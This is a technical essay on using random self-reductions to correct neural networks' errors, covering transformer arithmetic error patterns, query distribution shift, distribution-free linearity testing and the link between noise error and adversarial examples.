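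A low error rate on such a function also means very little. *Recovery Reductions in the Random Noise Model via Group Theory* (Nareddy and Mishra, 2025) gives the example of deciding whether a graph contains a group of half its vertices that are all connected to one another. A random graph almost never does, so a program that always answers "no" is right on nearly every graph.

Nobody has found a random self-reduction for labeling ordinary photographs. The corrector would need to turn one photograph into several others, each of which, taken alone, was a random photograph unrelated to the first. Their labels together would also have to determine the first photograph's label. Open-ended questions have the same problem, and many of them have no single correct answer, so there isn't a well-defined f to recover.

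### Why rewording a question is weaker

A user can still ask a language model the same question in several ways and take the most common answer. A good rewording has the same correct answer as the original, so recovering f(x) is trivial, but the queries are not independent of x. Every rewording of "What is the capital of Australia?" is about the capital of Australia, so if the model always answers "Sydney", the most common answer will be wrong. The one-sided split for multiplication failed in the same way, because all its queries stayed in the row that contained the errors.

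Nareddy and Mishra study a mathematical version of rewording. Renumbering the vertices of a graph doesn't change whether it contains a clique of a given size, meaning a set of that many vertices that are all connected to each other. Their algorithm runs the program on many renumbered copies of the graph and takes a vote. If a graph is so symmetric that it has few distinct copies, the algorithm solves it directly. The method works for satisfiability and several other NP-complete problems when the program is wrong on any fixed share of inputs below one half and the errors are placed at random. With overwhelming probability over that placement, the algorithm is right on every input.

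This doesn't contradict the barriers, which concern correctors that work for every placement of the errors. There are about 35 trillion possible graphs on ten numbered vertices, and each has at most 10!, or about 3.6 million, renumbered copies. If a program is wrong on all the copies of one graph and right everywhere else, its error rate is at most about one in ten million, but voting over renumberings can't correct those errors. Voting over renumberings or rewordings therefore depends on errors being randomly placed, or at least being in the minority within each group of equivalent inputs.

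Language models sometimes change their answers when a question is reworded. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) tested two small models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, on multiple-choice questions from the ARC benchmark. Rewording lowered accuracy by 6 to 10 percentage points, though some answers changed from wrong to right. A vote over rewordings might fix some mistakes, but it could also replace correct answers with wrong ones. The result for a given question depends on how often the model answers its different wordings correctly, which average benchmark accuracy does not measure.

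## Where neural networks go wrong on arithmetic and algebra

Most known random self-reductions are for functions from arithmetic and algebra, so a network's errors on these tasks can be compared directly with the errors a corrector can tolerate. Several studies have tested networks on numbers drawn uniformly at random, much as a classical corrector draws its queries. The errors they found often follow rules, some of which affect a small share of inputs and others most of them.

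### The greatest common divisor

Charton (2023), in *Learning the greatest common divisor*, trained small four-layer transformers to compute the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two whole numbers. The networks read each number as a string of digits in a chosen base. Charton drew the pairs uniformly between 1 and one million, generated new pairs throughout training, and tested on 100,000 pairs from the same distribution.

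In base 10, the network was right on 84.7% of the test pairs, and its wrong answers followed a simple rule. It got the GCD right when it was 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16, or one of these multiplied by 5 or 25. For any other GCD, it returned the largest of these numbers that divides the true GCD. For example, it returned 5 when the true GCD was 15, 1 when it was 7, and 2 when it was 6. The network gave the same answer for about 99.9% of the pairs that shared a GCD.

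The number base determines which greatest common divisors the network gets right. In base 10, a number's last digits show whether it is divisible by 2, 4, 5 or 25, but not whether it is divisible by 3. In base 30, which is 2 × 3 × 5, the network also handled multiples of 3, and its accuracy rose to 94.7%. In base 11, it was right on only 61.8% of pairs, barely better than a program that always answers 1.

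On uniformly random pairs, the base-10 network's error rate is 15.3%, below the 25% that a two-query corrector tolerates. Pairs in which both numbers are multiples of 3 make up one ninth of the inputs and account for nearly three quarters of the errors. But the user has no rule for computing the GCD from the network's answers on two uniformly random pairs.

The obvious candidate is the identity behind Euclid's algorithm: the GCD of a and b is also the GCD of a + kb and b, for any whole number k. Suppose the user wants the GCD of 48 and 18, which is 6. Taking k to be 1, 7 and 1,000 gives these queries:

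- 66 and 18
- 174 and 18
- 18,048 and 18

Each pair has a GCD of 6, so the network outputs 2 every time. The vote is unanimous but wrong, and using more values of k would not change the result.

This rewriting is not a random self-reduction, because its queries still depend on the input: the second number is always 18. Randomizing both numbers would not help. Adding multiples of each number to the other in turn can produce any pair with a GCD of 6, but no pair with a different GCD. Pairs with a GCD of 6 make up only 1.7% of all pairs, and the network is wrong on practically all of them. The one-sided split for multiplication failed for the same reason.

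Another identity can at least expose the mistake. Multiplying both numbers by 3 should triple the GCD, but the network still answers 2 for 144 and 54, whose GCD is 18. The two answers cannot both be right, although they don't show what the correct answer is. Multiplying by 5 would not expose the mistake, because the GCD becomes 30 and the network answers 10, which is exactly five times its earlier wrong answer.

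Charton built a second test set in which every GCD from 1 to 100 was equally common. The base-10 network got only 13 of these 100 GCDs right, so its accuracy was about 13% on this set, compared with about 85% on the first. In one run with equally common GCDs in the training data, accuracy on uniform pairs fell from 81% to 6% after another 300,000 training examples, while the number of GCDs the network got right stayed at 14. The network still grouped the pairs the same way, but its usual answer for the largest group had changed from 1 to 19.

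The errors also depend on how common an input is in the training data. When Charton drew the numbers uniformly, 90% of them were above 100,000, and the network almost never saw an easy case such as 6 and 9. Charton changed the training data so that one-digit numbers were as common as six-digit ones. On the same uniform test, the base-10 network's accuracy rose to 97.6%, and it got a GCD of 6 right. The remaining errors were just as regular. For a GCD of 13, for example, the network returned 1, and the Euclidean rewriting would be as useless there as it was for 6.

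### Errors that fill whole classes of input

Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, found a similar pattern in a harder function, which they call the long Collatz step. It starts from an odd number n and replaces n with (3n + 1)/2 until the result is even, then halves it until the result is odd again. Starting from 7, the sequence is 7, 11, 17, 26, 13, so the answer is 13. Computing the function takes two loops whose lengths depend on the last binary digits of n.

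Charton and Narayanan trained 56 networks, one for each number base from 2 to 57, on about 300 million random odd numbers below 10¹². Accuracy ranged from 25% in base 3 to 99.7% in bases 24 and 32. When inputs were grouped by their remainder modulo a large enough power of two, each network was right on either more than 95% or less than 1% of each group. For example, the base-11 network was nearly always right when the input left a remainder of 1, 9 or 11 modulo 16 and nearly always wrong otherwise, so its overall accuracy was 37%.

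Whether these errors are rare under uniform inputs depends on the base. In base 24, the network made 243 errors on 100,000 test inputs, mostly where one of the loops was unusually long. In base 11, errors occurred on more than 60% of inputs, too many for any classical corrector that returns a single answer.

An identity that relates only inputs in the same group fails to correct errors here, as it did for the GCD. Adding a multiple of 32 to 7 leaves its last five binary digits unchanged, so the lengths of both loops stay the same. The answer for 7 + 32m is 13 + 54m, so a user could choose a random m, query the network at 7 + 32m and subtract 54m to recover the answer for 7. But all these inputs leave a remainder of 7 when divided by 16, and the base-11 network is right on less than 1% of such inputs.

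The wrong answers also followed a pattern. In most odd bases, about 70% of them were exactly the right answer multiplied by a small power of two (2, 4, 8 and so on), because the network had in effect stopped the second loop too early. The pattern also depends little on the particular network, since the base-15 and base-17 networks were both right or both wrong on 98% of the same test inputs.

### Carries in addition

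Language models learn arithmetic from text, not uniform samples, but their errors are also far from random. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined the neurons that language models use when they answer a sum in one step. They describe the models as using a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single procedure for adding. For instance, one neuron responded to results between 4 and 6 and raised the scores of "5", "05" and "005". Together, several such imperfect rules usually favor the right answer. If so, errors should be more common on sums where the rules are weak or conflict.

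Carrying is one weak point. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, tested the model Qwen3-4B on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. For each column they computed a *carry potential*, the total of everything to its right, measured in units of that column. In 123 + 392 + 136, the last two digits of each number add up to 23 + 92 + 36 = 151, so the carry potential at the hundreds column is 1.51 and the carry is 1.

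Off-by-one digit errors were common where the carry potential was close to a whole number and rare where it was near the midpoint between two. This pattern fits a model in which the network estimates the carry potential with random noise (standard deviation about 0.05) and then rounds down. If the true value is 1.98, a little noise can turn a carry of 1 into a carry of 2.

For uniformly random numbers, about one column in ten has a carry potential within 0.05 of a whole number, so more than half of all ten-digit sums contain at least one such column. Random queries will therefore often include these borderline cases, and correction depends on how often the model fails on them.

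Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, ran a similar test on leading models of 2025, which newer models have since replaced. They asked each model to add two random numbers of the same length, with 100 problems at every length from 1 to 100 digits. Accuracy fell as the numbers grew, except for a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that usually ran a short program to do the addition. Two kinds of mistake explained 87.9% of the errors of Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% of those of GPT-5 and 92.4% of those of Gemini 2.5 Pro:

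- *Misalignment*: the model adds the numbers as if one of them were shifted sideways by a few places.
- *Close carries*: the model carries when a column adds up to 9, or fails to carry when it adds up to 10. In 10 + 19, for example, it might begin the answer with 3 instead of 2.

About 20% of columns in a random sum involve a close carry. In several models, the errors looked roughly as if the model failed at each close carry independently with some probability p, so it would get n of them right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A random 30-digit sum contains about six close carries. If p were 5%, the model would get all six right 74% of the time, just below the 75% that a two-query corrector needs. If p were 1%, the model would stay above 75% until the numbers had about 140 digits.

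Random queries can still help with an unusually hard sum. Suppose that p is 1% and every column of a 20-digit addition adds up to 9. The model would handle all twenty close carries correctly 82% of the time. A random sum of the same length has about four close carries, and the model would handle them all correctly 96% of the time. This is of little use for addition itself, since disguising the two numbers already requires additions. But in general, when errors are of this kind, a corrector replaces an input that has many weak points with several inputs that have an average number.

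Misalignment depends partly on how the model splits up a number. GPT-5 reads digits in groups of three, and it was more accurate on numbers whose length was a multiple of three. A corrector can exploit such a pattern because it can choose its domain. For 20-digit inputs, it could work modulo 10²¹ instead of 10²⁰, so that most queries have 21 digits.

Letting a model write out its working does not reliably improve its arithmetic. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, tested versions of Olmo-3-7B from three successive training stages on additions of two, four and six digits, with and without written working. On problems that a version completed both ways, only the final version was significantly more accurate with working, by 6.2 percentage points. That version also often failed to finish its output on six-digit problems, and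 a corrector would have to count those runs as errors.

### Multiplication

The two-sided split for multiplication makes four uniform queries and tolerates any error rate below one eighth. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) measured how far small language models are from that threshold. They gave five models 16,991 multiplications, including every product of two numbers with at most two digits each and random samples of larger ones. The models had to answer immediately, without tools or written working. Overall accuracy ranged from 25.0% for Llama-3.2-3B to 60.8% for Qwen3.5-0.8B.

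Accuracy fell quickly as the numbers got larger. Gemma-4-E2B was right on 40% of products of two two-digit numbers, 2.6% of two three-digit numbers, and 0.8% of a three-digit and a four-digit number. Accuracy also fell as the amount of carrying increased. Products that need no carries, such as 40 × 22, were the easiest, but they are rare among random pairs of larger numbers.

A user could keep every number in a corrector's queries to 99 or less by running the two-sided split once modulo 99 and once modulo 100. Those two remainders determine the product of any two two-digit numbers, since it is at most 9,801. But Qwen3.5-2B was right on only 66.6% of products of this size, and the guarantee needs more than 87.5%. If its errors on the four queries were independent, a trial would get all four right about 20% of the time. The correct answer might still win the vote if the wrong ones were scattered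 widely enough, but that isn't guaranteed.

Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were only 1.1% away from the right product on average. When the tens digit was wrong, it still had the correct parity 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% expected by chance. Being close does not help in an exact vote, because the recovery step adds four products and any errors in them. Regular errors can cancel in that sum or produce the same wrong total repeatedly, and accuracy alone does not show which will happen.

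The pattern also varies between models. The Llama and Gemma models showed no preference for the right parity. Bolton and colleagues also found that the noisy-rounding account of addition fitted Qwen3.5-2B's errors on two-digit products worse than a constant error rate did.

### The closest experiments to a corrected network

No known experiment has put a classical corrector around a trained network and measured the result. Erata and colleagues work with ordinary code, such as a function that computes the sigmoid from a 30-term series, and He and colleagues use the masking of group products in a proof about what fixed-depth networks can compute.

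Wen and colleagues corrected a network's answers using small classifiers trained to read the column sum and the carry potential from its internal activations. They replaced a digit when it was inconsistent with both. This raised the share of correct digits from 86.3% to 89.6%, whereas prompting the model again lowered it to 79.9%. Unlike a classical corrector, the method needs access to the network's activations and a set of solved sums to train the classifiers.

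The closest experiment to self-correction comes from cryptography. In *SALSA*, Wenger, Chen and colleagues (2022) first trained transformers to multiply by a hidden number s modulo a prime q. This function is linear and the training inputs were uniform, so the network's test accuracy is also its accuracy on the linear corrector's queries. The networks learned the task well for primes of up to 22 bits (about four million), with a target of 95% test accuracy. At that accuracy, each two-query trial would fail at most 10% of the time, and a vote over 44 trials would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong.

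Wenger and colleagues did not run this corrector. They moved on to a harder problem, in which the secret s is a list of zeros and ones and the network sees random lists a together with noisy values of a·s modulo q, the sum of the entries of a at the positions where s has a 1. Their network learned this only partly, but they could still use it to recover the secret:

1. Take a list a for which the noisy value is known, and add a random number to its i-th entry. The new list is again uniformly random.
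2. Ask the network for its value at the new list.
3. If the i-th entry of s is 0, the change should make no difference, and the network's answer should tend to stay near the known value. If the entry is 1, the answer should move by a random amount.
4. Repeat with many lists, decide whether the entry is 0 or 1, and go on to the next entry.

The method can work when more than 30% of the network's answers fall within a tenth of q of the right value, compared with 20% for random guesses. Using it and a second, simpler test, Wenger and colleagues recovered secrets with 30 to 128 entries, most of them zero. Like a self-corrector, the method sends the network randomly shifted inputs and relies on the target function being linear. But it returns the secret instead of a corrected answer, and anyone with the secret can compute the function without the network.

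The same is true of the simpler task. The function's value at 1 is s itself, so a single successful correction at that point would make the network unnecessary. Correcting one of these networks would be a clean test of the theory but have little practical use.

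## Random queries outside the training distribution

Wenger and colleagues trained their networks on uniform inputs, but most networks learn from collected data, in which some inputs are far more common than others. These networks may have seen few inputs like a corrector's uniformly random queries.

The user can't avoid this by choosing r so that the queries stay within the training distribution. If r were always below 100, for example, x + r would be close to x, and a block of errors around x would make every trial wrong.

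### From the natural error rate to the query error rate

Let N(x) be the probability of input x under the natural distribution, Q(x) its probability as a query, and E the error set. Then

error(P, f, Q) = Σ Q(x) = Σ [Q(x)/N(x)] · N(x) ≤ C · error(P, f, N),

where the sums run over the inputs in E and C is the largest value of Q(x)/N(x) anywhere in the domain. The bound holds because no error can count more than C times as heavily for the corrector as it does in the natural test. If the corrector can query an input that has no natural mass, C is infinite and there is no bound.

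Suppose a model is meant to multiply by a fixed number modulo one million, and its inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000. The natural distribution is log-uniform, meaning that the probability of i is proportional to 1/i, so two-digit numbers are about as common as six-digit ones. *Toward a Theory of Evaluability* (Talwar, 2026), which also applies self-correctors to model evaluation, gives the probability of an input above t as 1 − H_t/H_K, where K is the largest number and H_m is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, or roughly ln m + 0.577. With K at one million and t at 500,000, this is 1 − 13.70/14.39, or about 5%, compared with 50% for uniform queries.

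A model that is wrong on exactly the numbers above 500,000 therefore looks 95% accurate, but its error rate on the corrector's queries is 50%, twice the limit for the two-query corrector. At 750,000, where the model is wrong, only a quarter of the trials use two right answers. At 500,000 the model is right, but every trial of the corrector fails because r and 500,000 + r always lie in opposite halves of the range, so one of the two answers is always wrong.

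In this example, C is H_K, or 14.4, because the ratio Q(x)/N(x) is largest at one million. The bound on the model's query error rate is therefore 14.4 × 4.8%, or 69%, while the true rate is 50%. For a given natural error rate, the query error rate is highest when all the errors are at the top of the range. The top quarter has 2.0% of the natural mass, so a model with a natural error rate below 2.0% is accurate enough for the two-query corrector, wherever its errors lie.

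The ratio can be much larger when an input has many parts. Suppose natural inputs are 100-bit strings in which each bit is independently 1 with probability 40%. Each bit can raise the ratio by a factor of 0.5/0.4 = 1.25, so the ratio can reach 1.25¹⁰⁰, or about 5 billion. A model that should compute a linear function of these strings but fails whenever a string has 50 or more ones is wrong on 2.7% of natural strings and 54% of uniform ones. No single bit of a uniform string is unusual, but uniform strings often have a number of ones that was rare in training.

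Unlike most distribution shifts, this one can be known in advance, because the corrector's user writes the code that generates the queries. A hospital that installs a new scanner, by contrast, may not know how its images will differ from the old ones. The user can draw millions of queries before relying on the network and, with a trusted way to compute f, can train the network on them or measure its error rate. In debate protocols, an opponent can induce questions unlike the natural ones, so the user knows less in advance about what the network will be asked.

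### Training for the queries

The most direct remedy is to train or fine-tune the network on the query distribution, which requires f's value at each random training input. If there is a slow but trusted program for f, getting these values takes only computing time, and the network's remaining advantage over that program is speed. If the developer knows f only through collected data, the labels may not exist. For example, no auditor has decided whether a tax filing with random numbers in every box is fraudulent, because nobody has submitted one.

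Even when labels are easy to generate, uniform training data may be a poor choice. Saxena, Alfarano and colleagues (2024), in *Making Hard Problems Easier with Custom Data Distributions and Loss Regularization*, trained transformers to add a list of numbers modulo a prime q and tested them on uniformly random lists. For 16 numbers modulo 257, a network trained on uniform lists came within 0.005q of the correct answer on only 1.2% of the tests, little better than guessing. When they varied how many entries in each training list were zero, which added easy sums to the training data, the same architecture reached 99.8% on the same uniform test.

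The networks learned to sum sparse lists, which have few nonzero entries, before they learned longer sums. But including too many sparse lists in training lowered the final result. For 128 numbers modulo 257, the better training mixture reached 96.1%, while one with more sparse lists reached 92.7%.

These percentages include near misses. For the largest modulus, 974,269, an answer can be off by more than 4,800 and still count as accurate, so the percentages don't measure the exact error rate that the vote depends on. Saxena and colleagues do report exact accuracy for parity, which is 1 when a string has an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. Parity is a linear function of bit strings, so the two-query corrector applies to it. Networks trained only on 256-bit strings got 50.2% of them right, no better than guessing. When the training data also included shorter strings, accuracy at 256 bits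 rose to as much as 99.4%. If the test strings were uniform, each trial of the corrector on that network would fail at most 1.2% of the time, and about 30 trials would bring the chance of a wrong vote below one in a million.

Charton's GCD networks also did better on uniform pairs after training on non-uniform ones. *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* (2025) proves that an efficient learner may be able to learn a class of yes-or-no functions from a distribution other than the test distribution, but not from the test distribution itself. A developer should therefore measure the network's error rate on the query distribution, but may need to train it on a different one.

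### Certificates from learning theory

Some results on distribution shift give a bound even where the natural data have no mass. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, states a standard one for functions with two possible outputs. It uses a class of candidate functions, such as all linear functions of 100 bits. In the corrector's setting, P's error rate on the queries is at most the sum of three quantities:

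- P's error rate on natural inputs.
- The *joint error*, which is the lowest total error rate on natural inputs and queries that any single candidate achieves.
- The *discrepancy*. For each candidate, take how often P disagrees with it on the queries and subtract how often they disagree on natural inputs. The discrepancy is the largest such difference.

In general, estimating the joint error requires labels from the new distribution. A corrector's user has an easier case, because the joint error is zero if f is one of the candidates. The discrepancy depends only on P's answers and the candidates, so the user can estimate it with only unlabeled inputs, which can be generated freely.

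For the model that fails on strings with 50 or more ones, the discrepancy is at least 51 percentage points, because P's disagreement with f rises from 2.7% to 54%. The bound is therefore too high to be reassuring, as it should be. A user who didn't know f would have to discover this by searching the candidates for the one with the largest difference. Stavropoulos notes that estimating such discrepancies can be computationally intractable even for simple classes. When the search is easy, the user may be able to find f itself and not need a corrector. For instance, 100 suitably chosen labeled examples determine a linear function of 100 bits.

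Another approach, *testable learning with distribution shift*, gives the learning algorithm labeled training examples and unlabeled inputs from the new distribution. The algorithm either returns a model with a guarantee on the new distribution or rejects and returns no model. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) presents an efficient algorithm of this kind for networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units, provided the training distribution is bounded and satisfies a further technical condition. If the algorithm were given a corrector's queries as the unlabeled inputs and did not reject, its guarantee would cover the distribution that the corrector needs.

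The guarantee is for a model that the algorithm trains itself, so it doesn't help a user who already has a large network from someone else. It also concerns functions with real-valued outputs, where a small average error doesn't mean the answers are exactly right. In the version for yes-or-no functions that Stavropoulos describes, the algorithm only has to accept when the two distributions are the same, so it may always reject if the training data are natural and the queries are uniform.

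### Queries distributed like the data

The user can change the reduction instead of the network, so that each query taken alone looks like a natural input. Kopparty and Saraf study this for linear functions in *Tolerant Linearity Testing and Locally Testable Codes*. One reason they give is that a black box may run quickly only on inputs from its usual distribution, so asking for its values elsewhere might be unreasonable.

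Their condition concerns a distribution μ on an abelian group, which is a set with a well-behaved addition, such as the numbers modulo n or bit strings under *exclusive or*. They call μ *(η, k)-uniformly-correlatable* (with ε in place of η) if it is possible to draw a random k × k table of group elements with two properties:

- Each entry, taken alone, has the distribution μ.
- The row sums and column sums together are within statistical distance η of uniform, among all lists of sums in which the rows and the columns have the same total.

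The entries of a table depend on one another, just as the two queries of the linear corrector do. The rows are enough to build a corrector. When η is zero, it works as follows:

1. Draw r uniformly from the group.
2. Draw a row y₁, …, yₖ from among those that sum to x + r, and a row z₁, …, zₖ from among those that sum to r.
3. Query P at all 2k entries, add its answers on the first row, and subtract its answers on the second.

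If P answers every query correctly, linearity makes the result f(x + r) − f(r) = f(x). Each query has distribution μ because x + r and r are both uniform, like the sum of an ordinary row, and drawing a uniform sum and then a row with that sum gives the same distribution as drawing the row directly. By the union bound, a trial fails with probability at most 2k times P's *natural* error rate, for any x.

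Kopparty and Saraf prove that the condition holds exactly (η = 0) for bit strings if the bits are independent (a product distribution) and each is 1 with a probability between γ and 1 − γ. Some k proportional to 1/γ is enough.

In the 100-bit example, each bit of the natural data is 1 with probability 40%, and rows of two strings are enough for a corrector. At each position, the row's two bits must add up to a given value modulo 2. If that value is 1, the user picks 01 or 10 with equal probability. If it is 0, the user picks 11 with probability 30% and 00 otherwise. The required value is 0 or 1 equally often, so each bit is 1 with probability ½ × 50% + ½ × 30% = 40%, as in the natural data.

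The corrector now makes four queries per trial, each distributed like a natural string. The model that fails on strings with 50 or more ones gets 2.7% of natural strings wrong, so a trial fails at most 11% of the time. A vote over trials therefore corrects the model at every x. The same model's error rate was 54% with uniform queries.

The number of queries grows as the bits become more lopsided. If each bit is 1 only 10% of the time, rows of five strings work. At each position, the user sets all five bits to 0 when they must sum to 0, and sets one randomly chosen bit to 1 and the rest to 0 when they must sum to 1. A trial then needs ten queries, and the natural error rate must be below 5%. If each bit is 1 only 1% of the time, the same construction needs 100 queries and an error rate below 0.5%.

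Matching the queries to the data doesn't always help. For the log-uniform integers, a simple construction uses rows of 15 numbers. One number, in a random position, is uniform, which makes the sum uniform. The other 14 come from a distribution chosen so that each position is log-uniform overall, which is possible because C is 14.4, below 15. But each trial needs 30 queries, so the construction tolerates a natural error rate of only 1.7%, slightly less than the 2.0% for ordinary uniform queries. Matching helps much more for the bit strings because the corrector can adjust each bit separately.

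The user also has to know μ well enough to draw rows with a given sum. Drawing them is easy for independent bits but hard for most real data, whose parts depend on one another in unknown ways. Some distributions make correction impossible for certain inputs. If all the natural inputs are even and the modulus is even, every sum or difference of them is even, so no combination of natural queries can give the answer for an odd x.

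A tester uses the columns of the table, making 4k queries and comparing P's answers across correlated rows. When η is zero, its rejection rate estimates how far P is from the nearest linear function under μ, to within factors proportional to k. Kopparty and Saraf call such a test *tolerant* because a program with few errors under μ usually passes. They prove similar results for two other families of distributions. One consists of distributions on bit strings in which a string's probability doesn't depend on the order of its bits, again provided the strings have neither too few nor too many ones.

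Little of this work goes beyond linear functions. Goldwasser and colleagues use correlated sampling in convex sets for their backdoor defense, and they also treat polynomials. Erata and colleagues describe samples with other marginal distributions as interesting but beyond the scope of their paper.

### Testing on one distribution and querying on another

*Distribution-free testing* keeps the uniform queries but measures errors under the natural distribution, which the tester doesn't need to know in advance. The tester can query P anywhere and can draw samples from an unknown distribution D. It must accept P if P is linear, and must reject P if every linear function differs from it on at least a fraction ε of D. Halevy and Kushilevitz showed how to use a self-corrector for this. Bshouty (2020), in *An Optimal Tester for k-Linear*, applies the method to functions of bit strings:

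1. Run the self-tester for linear functions on uniformly random inputs. If P passes, it is probably close to some linear function g on uniform inputs.
2. Draw an input z from D, and compute g(z) with the two-query corrector.
3. Compare the result with P(z). Repeat with new samples, and reject if the two ever differ.

For linear functions, the number of queries is proportional to 1/ε. If P differs from g on 1% of natural inputs, about 300 samples have a 95% chance of including at least one such input.

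This test can find errors on natural inputs without labels, because the corrected value stands in for the right answer. But the corrector still requires P to be close to g on uniform inputs. Kopparty and Saraf call the test intolerant because its queries don't follow the natural distribution. A network that is right on every natural input and wrong on most others would fail the first step. A network with the opposite pattern would pass the first step and fail the third, and a corrector could then repair it.

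For functions of real numbers, there is no uniform distribution over the whole domain. Fleming and Yoshida (2020), in *Distribution-Free Testing of Linear Functions on Rn*, use the standard Gaussian instead, in which each coordinate independently follows a bell curve centered on zero. This causes a new problem when the user wants f at a point p far from zero. If x is drawn from the Gaussian, then p − x follows a bell curve centered on p.

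Their solution is to shrink p first. They divide it by a whole number k, large enough to bring p/k within a distance of 1/50 from the origin. The distribution of p/k − x is then almost the same as that of x, since the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event differ by at most 0.01. If f is additive, meaning that f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y), it satisfies

f(p) = k · [f(p/k − x) + f(x)],

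so the corrector can take a vote over many Gaussian choices of x. The resulting tester for additivity needs on the order of (1/ε) log(1/ε) queries, however many coordinates the inputs have. Fleming and Yoshida also prove that a tester for linearity that sees P's values only at sampled points needs a number of samples proportional to the number of coordinates, even if the natural distribution is itself the standard Gaussian. The advantage comes from choosing related queries.

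Their method compares values exactly, which is a problem for a network with approximate real-valued outputs. With 100 coordinates, a typical Gaussian point is about 10 units from the origin, so k is about 500. Multiplying by k turns an error of 0.001 in the sum of two answers into an error of 0.5 in the corrected value. Arora and colleagues later built a tester for low-degree polynomials that allows approximate answers. But as Goldwasser and colleagues point out, it guarantees acceptance only if P is close to a polynomial at every point, so the guarantee doesn't cover a model with a few badly wrong answers.

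Outside such algebraic classes, distribution-free testing can require many more queries. *Distribution-Free Testing Lower Bounds for Basic Boolean Functions* (2009) contrasts linear functions and low-degree polynomials with monotone functions, whose output never falls from 1 to 0 when an input bit rises from 0 to 1. The number of queries needed to test the first two doesn't depend on n, the number of input bits. For monotone functions, it is polynomial in n under the uniform distribution but exponential when the distribution is unknown. Monotone functions have no identity like f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r), so their values at random inputs don't determine the value at a particular natural input.

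## Adversarial examples, random noise and voting over noisy copies

An attacker can make an image classifier fail on almost any picture by making a change too small to see. The classifier's errors can still be rare, because even rare errors can lie close to almost every input.

Suppose a model should compute a linear function of 10,000-bit strings but fails on every string with 5,117 or more ones. A uniformly random string has 5,000 ones on average, with a standard deviation of 50, so the model is wrong on about 1% of strings. Just over half of all strings have at least 5,000 ones, and an attacker can make the model fail on any of these by changing at most 117 zeros to ones, or 1.2% of the bits. For 99% of strings, 233 changes are enough.

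### The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality

A similar result holds for images with random noise. We treat an image as a list of n numbers and add to each number an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. We write μ for the share of these noisy copies that fall in the error set E.

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality concerns how many noisy copies lie within a distance t of E. Of all sets that contain a given share of the noisy copies, the one with the fewest copies nearby is a *half-space*, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. In symbols, let d(z, E) be the distance from a noisy copy z to the nearest error, and let Φ(a) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below a. Then

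Pr[d(z, E) ≤ t] ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + t/σ).

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, use this to work out how close the errors must be:

1. Set t to −σΦ⁻¹(μ), which is positive when μ is below 1/2.
2. The right-hand side becomes Φ(0), which is 1/2.
3. At least half of the noisy copies therefore lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error.

When μ is 1%, half of the copies lie within 2.33σ of an error, and 99% lie within twice that distance. These distances grow only slowly as the error rate falls. At one error in a million, half of the copies are still within 4.75σ of an error.

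The noise is much longer. Its squared length is a sum of n squares that average σ² each, so its length is about σ√n. A 32 × 32 pixel image with three color values per pixel has 3,072 numbers, which makes the noise about 55σ long. A typical noisy copy is therefore about 24 times closer to an error than to the original image.

The difference arises because random noise spreads its length over all n directions and moves the input only about σ in any one of them, while an attacker can put the whole change into the one direction that leads to an error.

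The inequality applies to the noisy copies, not to the clean image at their center. If E is a half-space, the clean image is also exactly −σΦ⁻¹(μ) from the nearest error, but for other shapes this distance can be different. For example, suppose the errors are all the points more than about 57σ from the clean image. They still make up about 1% of the noisy copies, and most copies are within 2σ of an error, but the clean image is about 57σ from the nearest error.

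### How real classifiers compare

Ford and colleagues tested whether real classifiers behave as if their errors formed a half-space. They used three networks trained on CIFAR-10, which contains small pictures in ten classes, and two trained on ImageNet, which contains photographs in 1,000 classes. Some had been trained on noisy images, and one had undergone *adversarial training*, in which the developer adds newly generated adversarial examples to the data as training proceeds.

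For each test image, they found the noise level σ at which the network mislabeled 1% of the noisy copies. They then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent, an attack that repeatedly nudges the image in the direction that most increases the network's loss. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the 2.33σ predicted if the errors filled a half-space. The prediction was least accurate for the adversarially trained network, whose errors were farther away than predicted.

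In one example, an ImageNet network labeled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle" at a noise level of 0.08, which put each copy a distance of about 31 from the original. If the images with that label filled a half-space, the nearest one would be 0.246 from the original. An attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189, and an attack that accepted any wrong label found an error at 0.024.

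Ford and colleagues compared the networks with the inequality by attacking 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and taking the median distance to an error. For all five networks, this distance was already close to the largest that the inequality allows. The attack can miss nearer errors, so the true distances may be smaller. A developer therefore has to reduce the error rate in noise to move errors farther from noisy images. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 reduced this rate, but several published defenses that later attacks had broken did not.

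Reducing a network's error rate on noisy images is difficult. A CIFAR-10 network trained with noise of 0.15 classified 99.9% of the noisy training images correctly, but only 77.5% of the noisy test images.

The link between noise and adversarial examples also has exceptions. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, an adversarially trained network resisted small changes but correctly classified only 78.2% of images with noise of 0.3, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. The adversarially trained network seems to have learned to round each pixel to black or white, which removes small changes but not large ones.

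### Are nearby errors inevitable?

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, prove that errors lie close to most inputs for a much wider range of distributions than the Gaussian. They require *concentration of measure*, which means that any set containing at least half of the probability lies close to almost all of the rest. Their argument takes two steps:

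1. Suppose that the errors make up 1% of inputs and that at least half of all inputs are far from any error. By concentration, that half is close to almost every input, including some of the errors, which is a contradiction. So the errors are close to at least half of all inputs.
2. By concentration again, this half is close to almost every input. An attacker can therefore move almost any input into the error set in two short steps.

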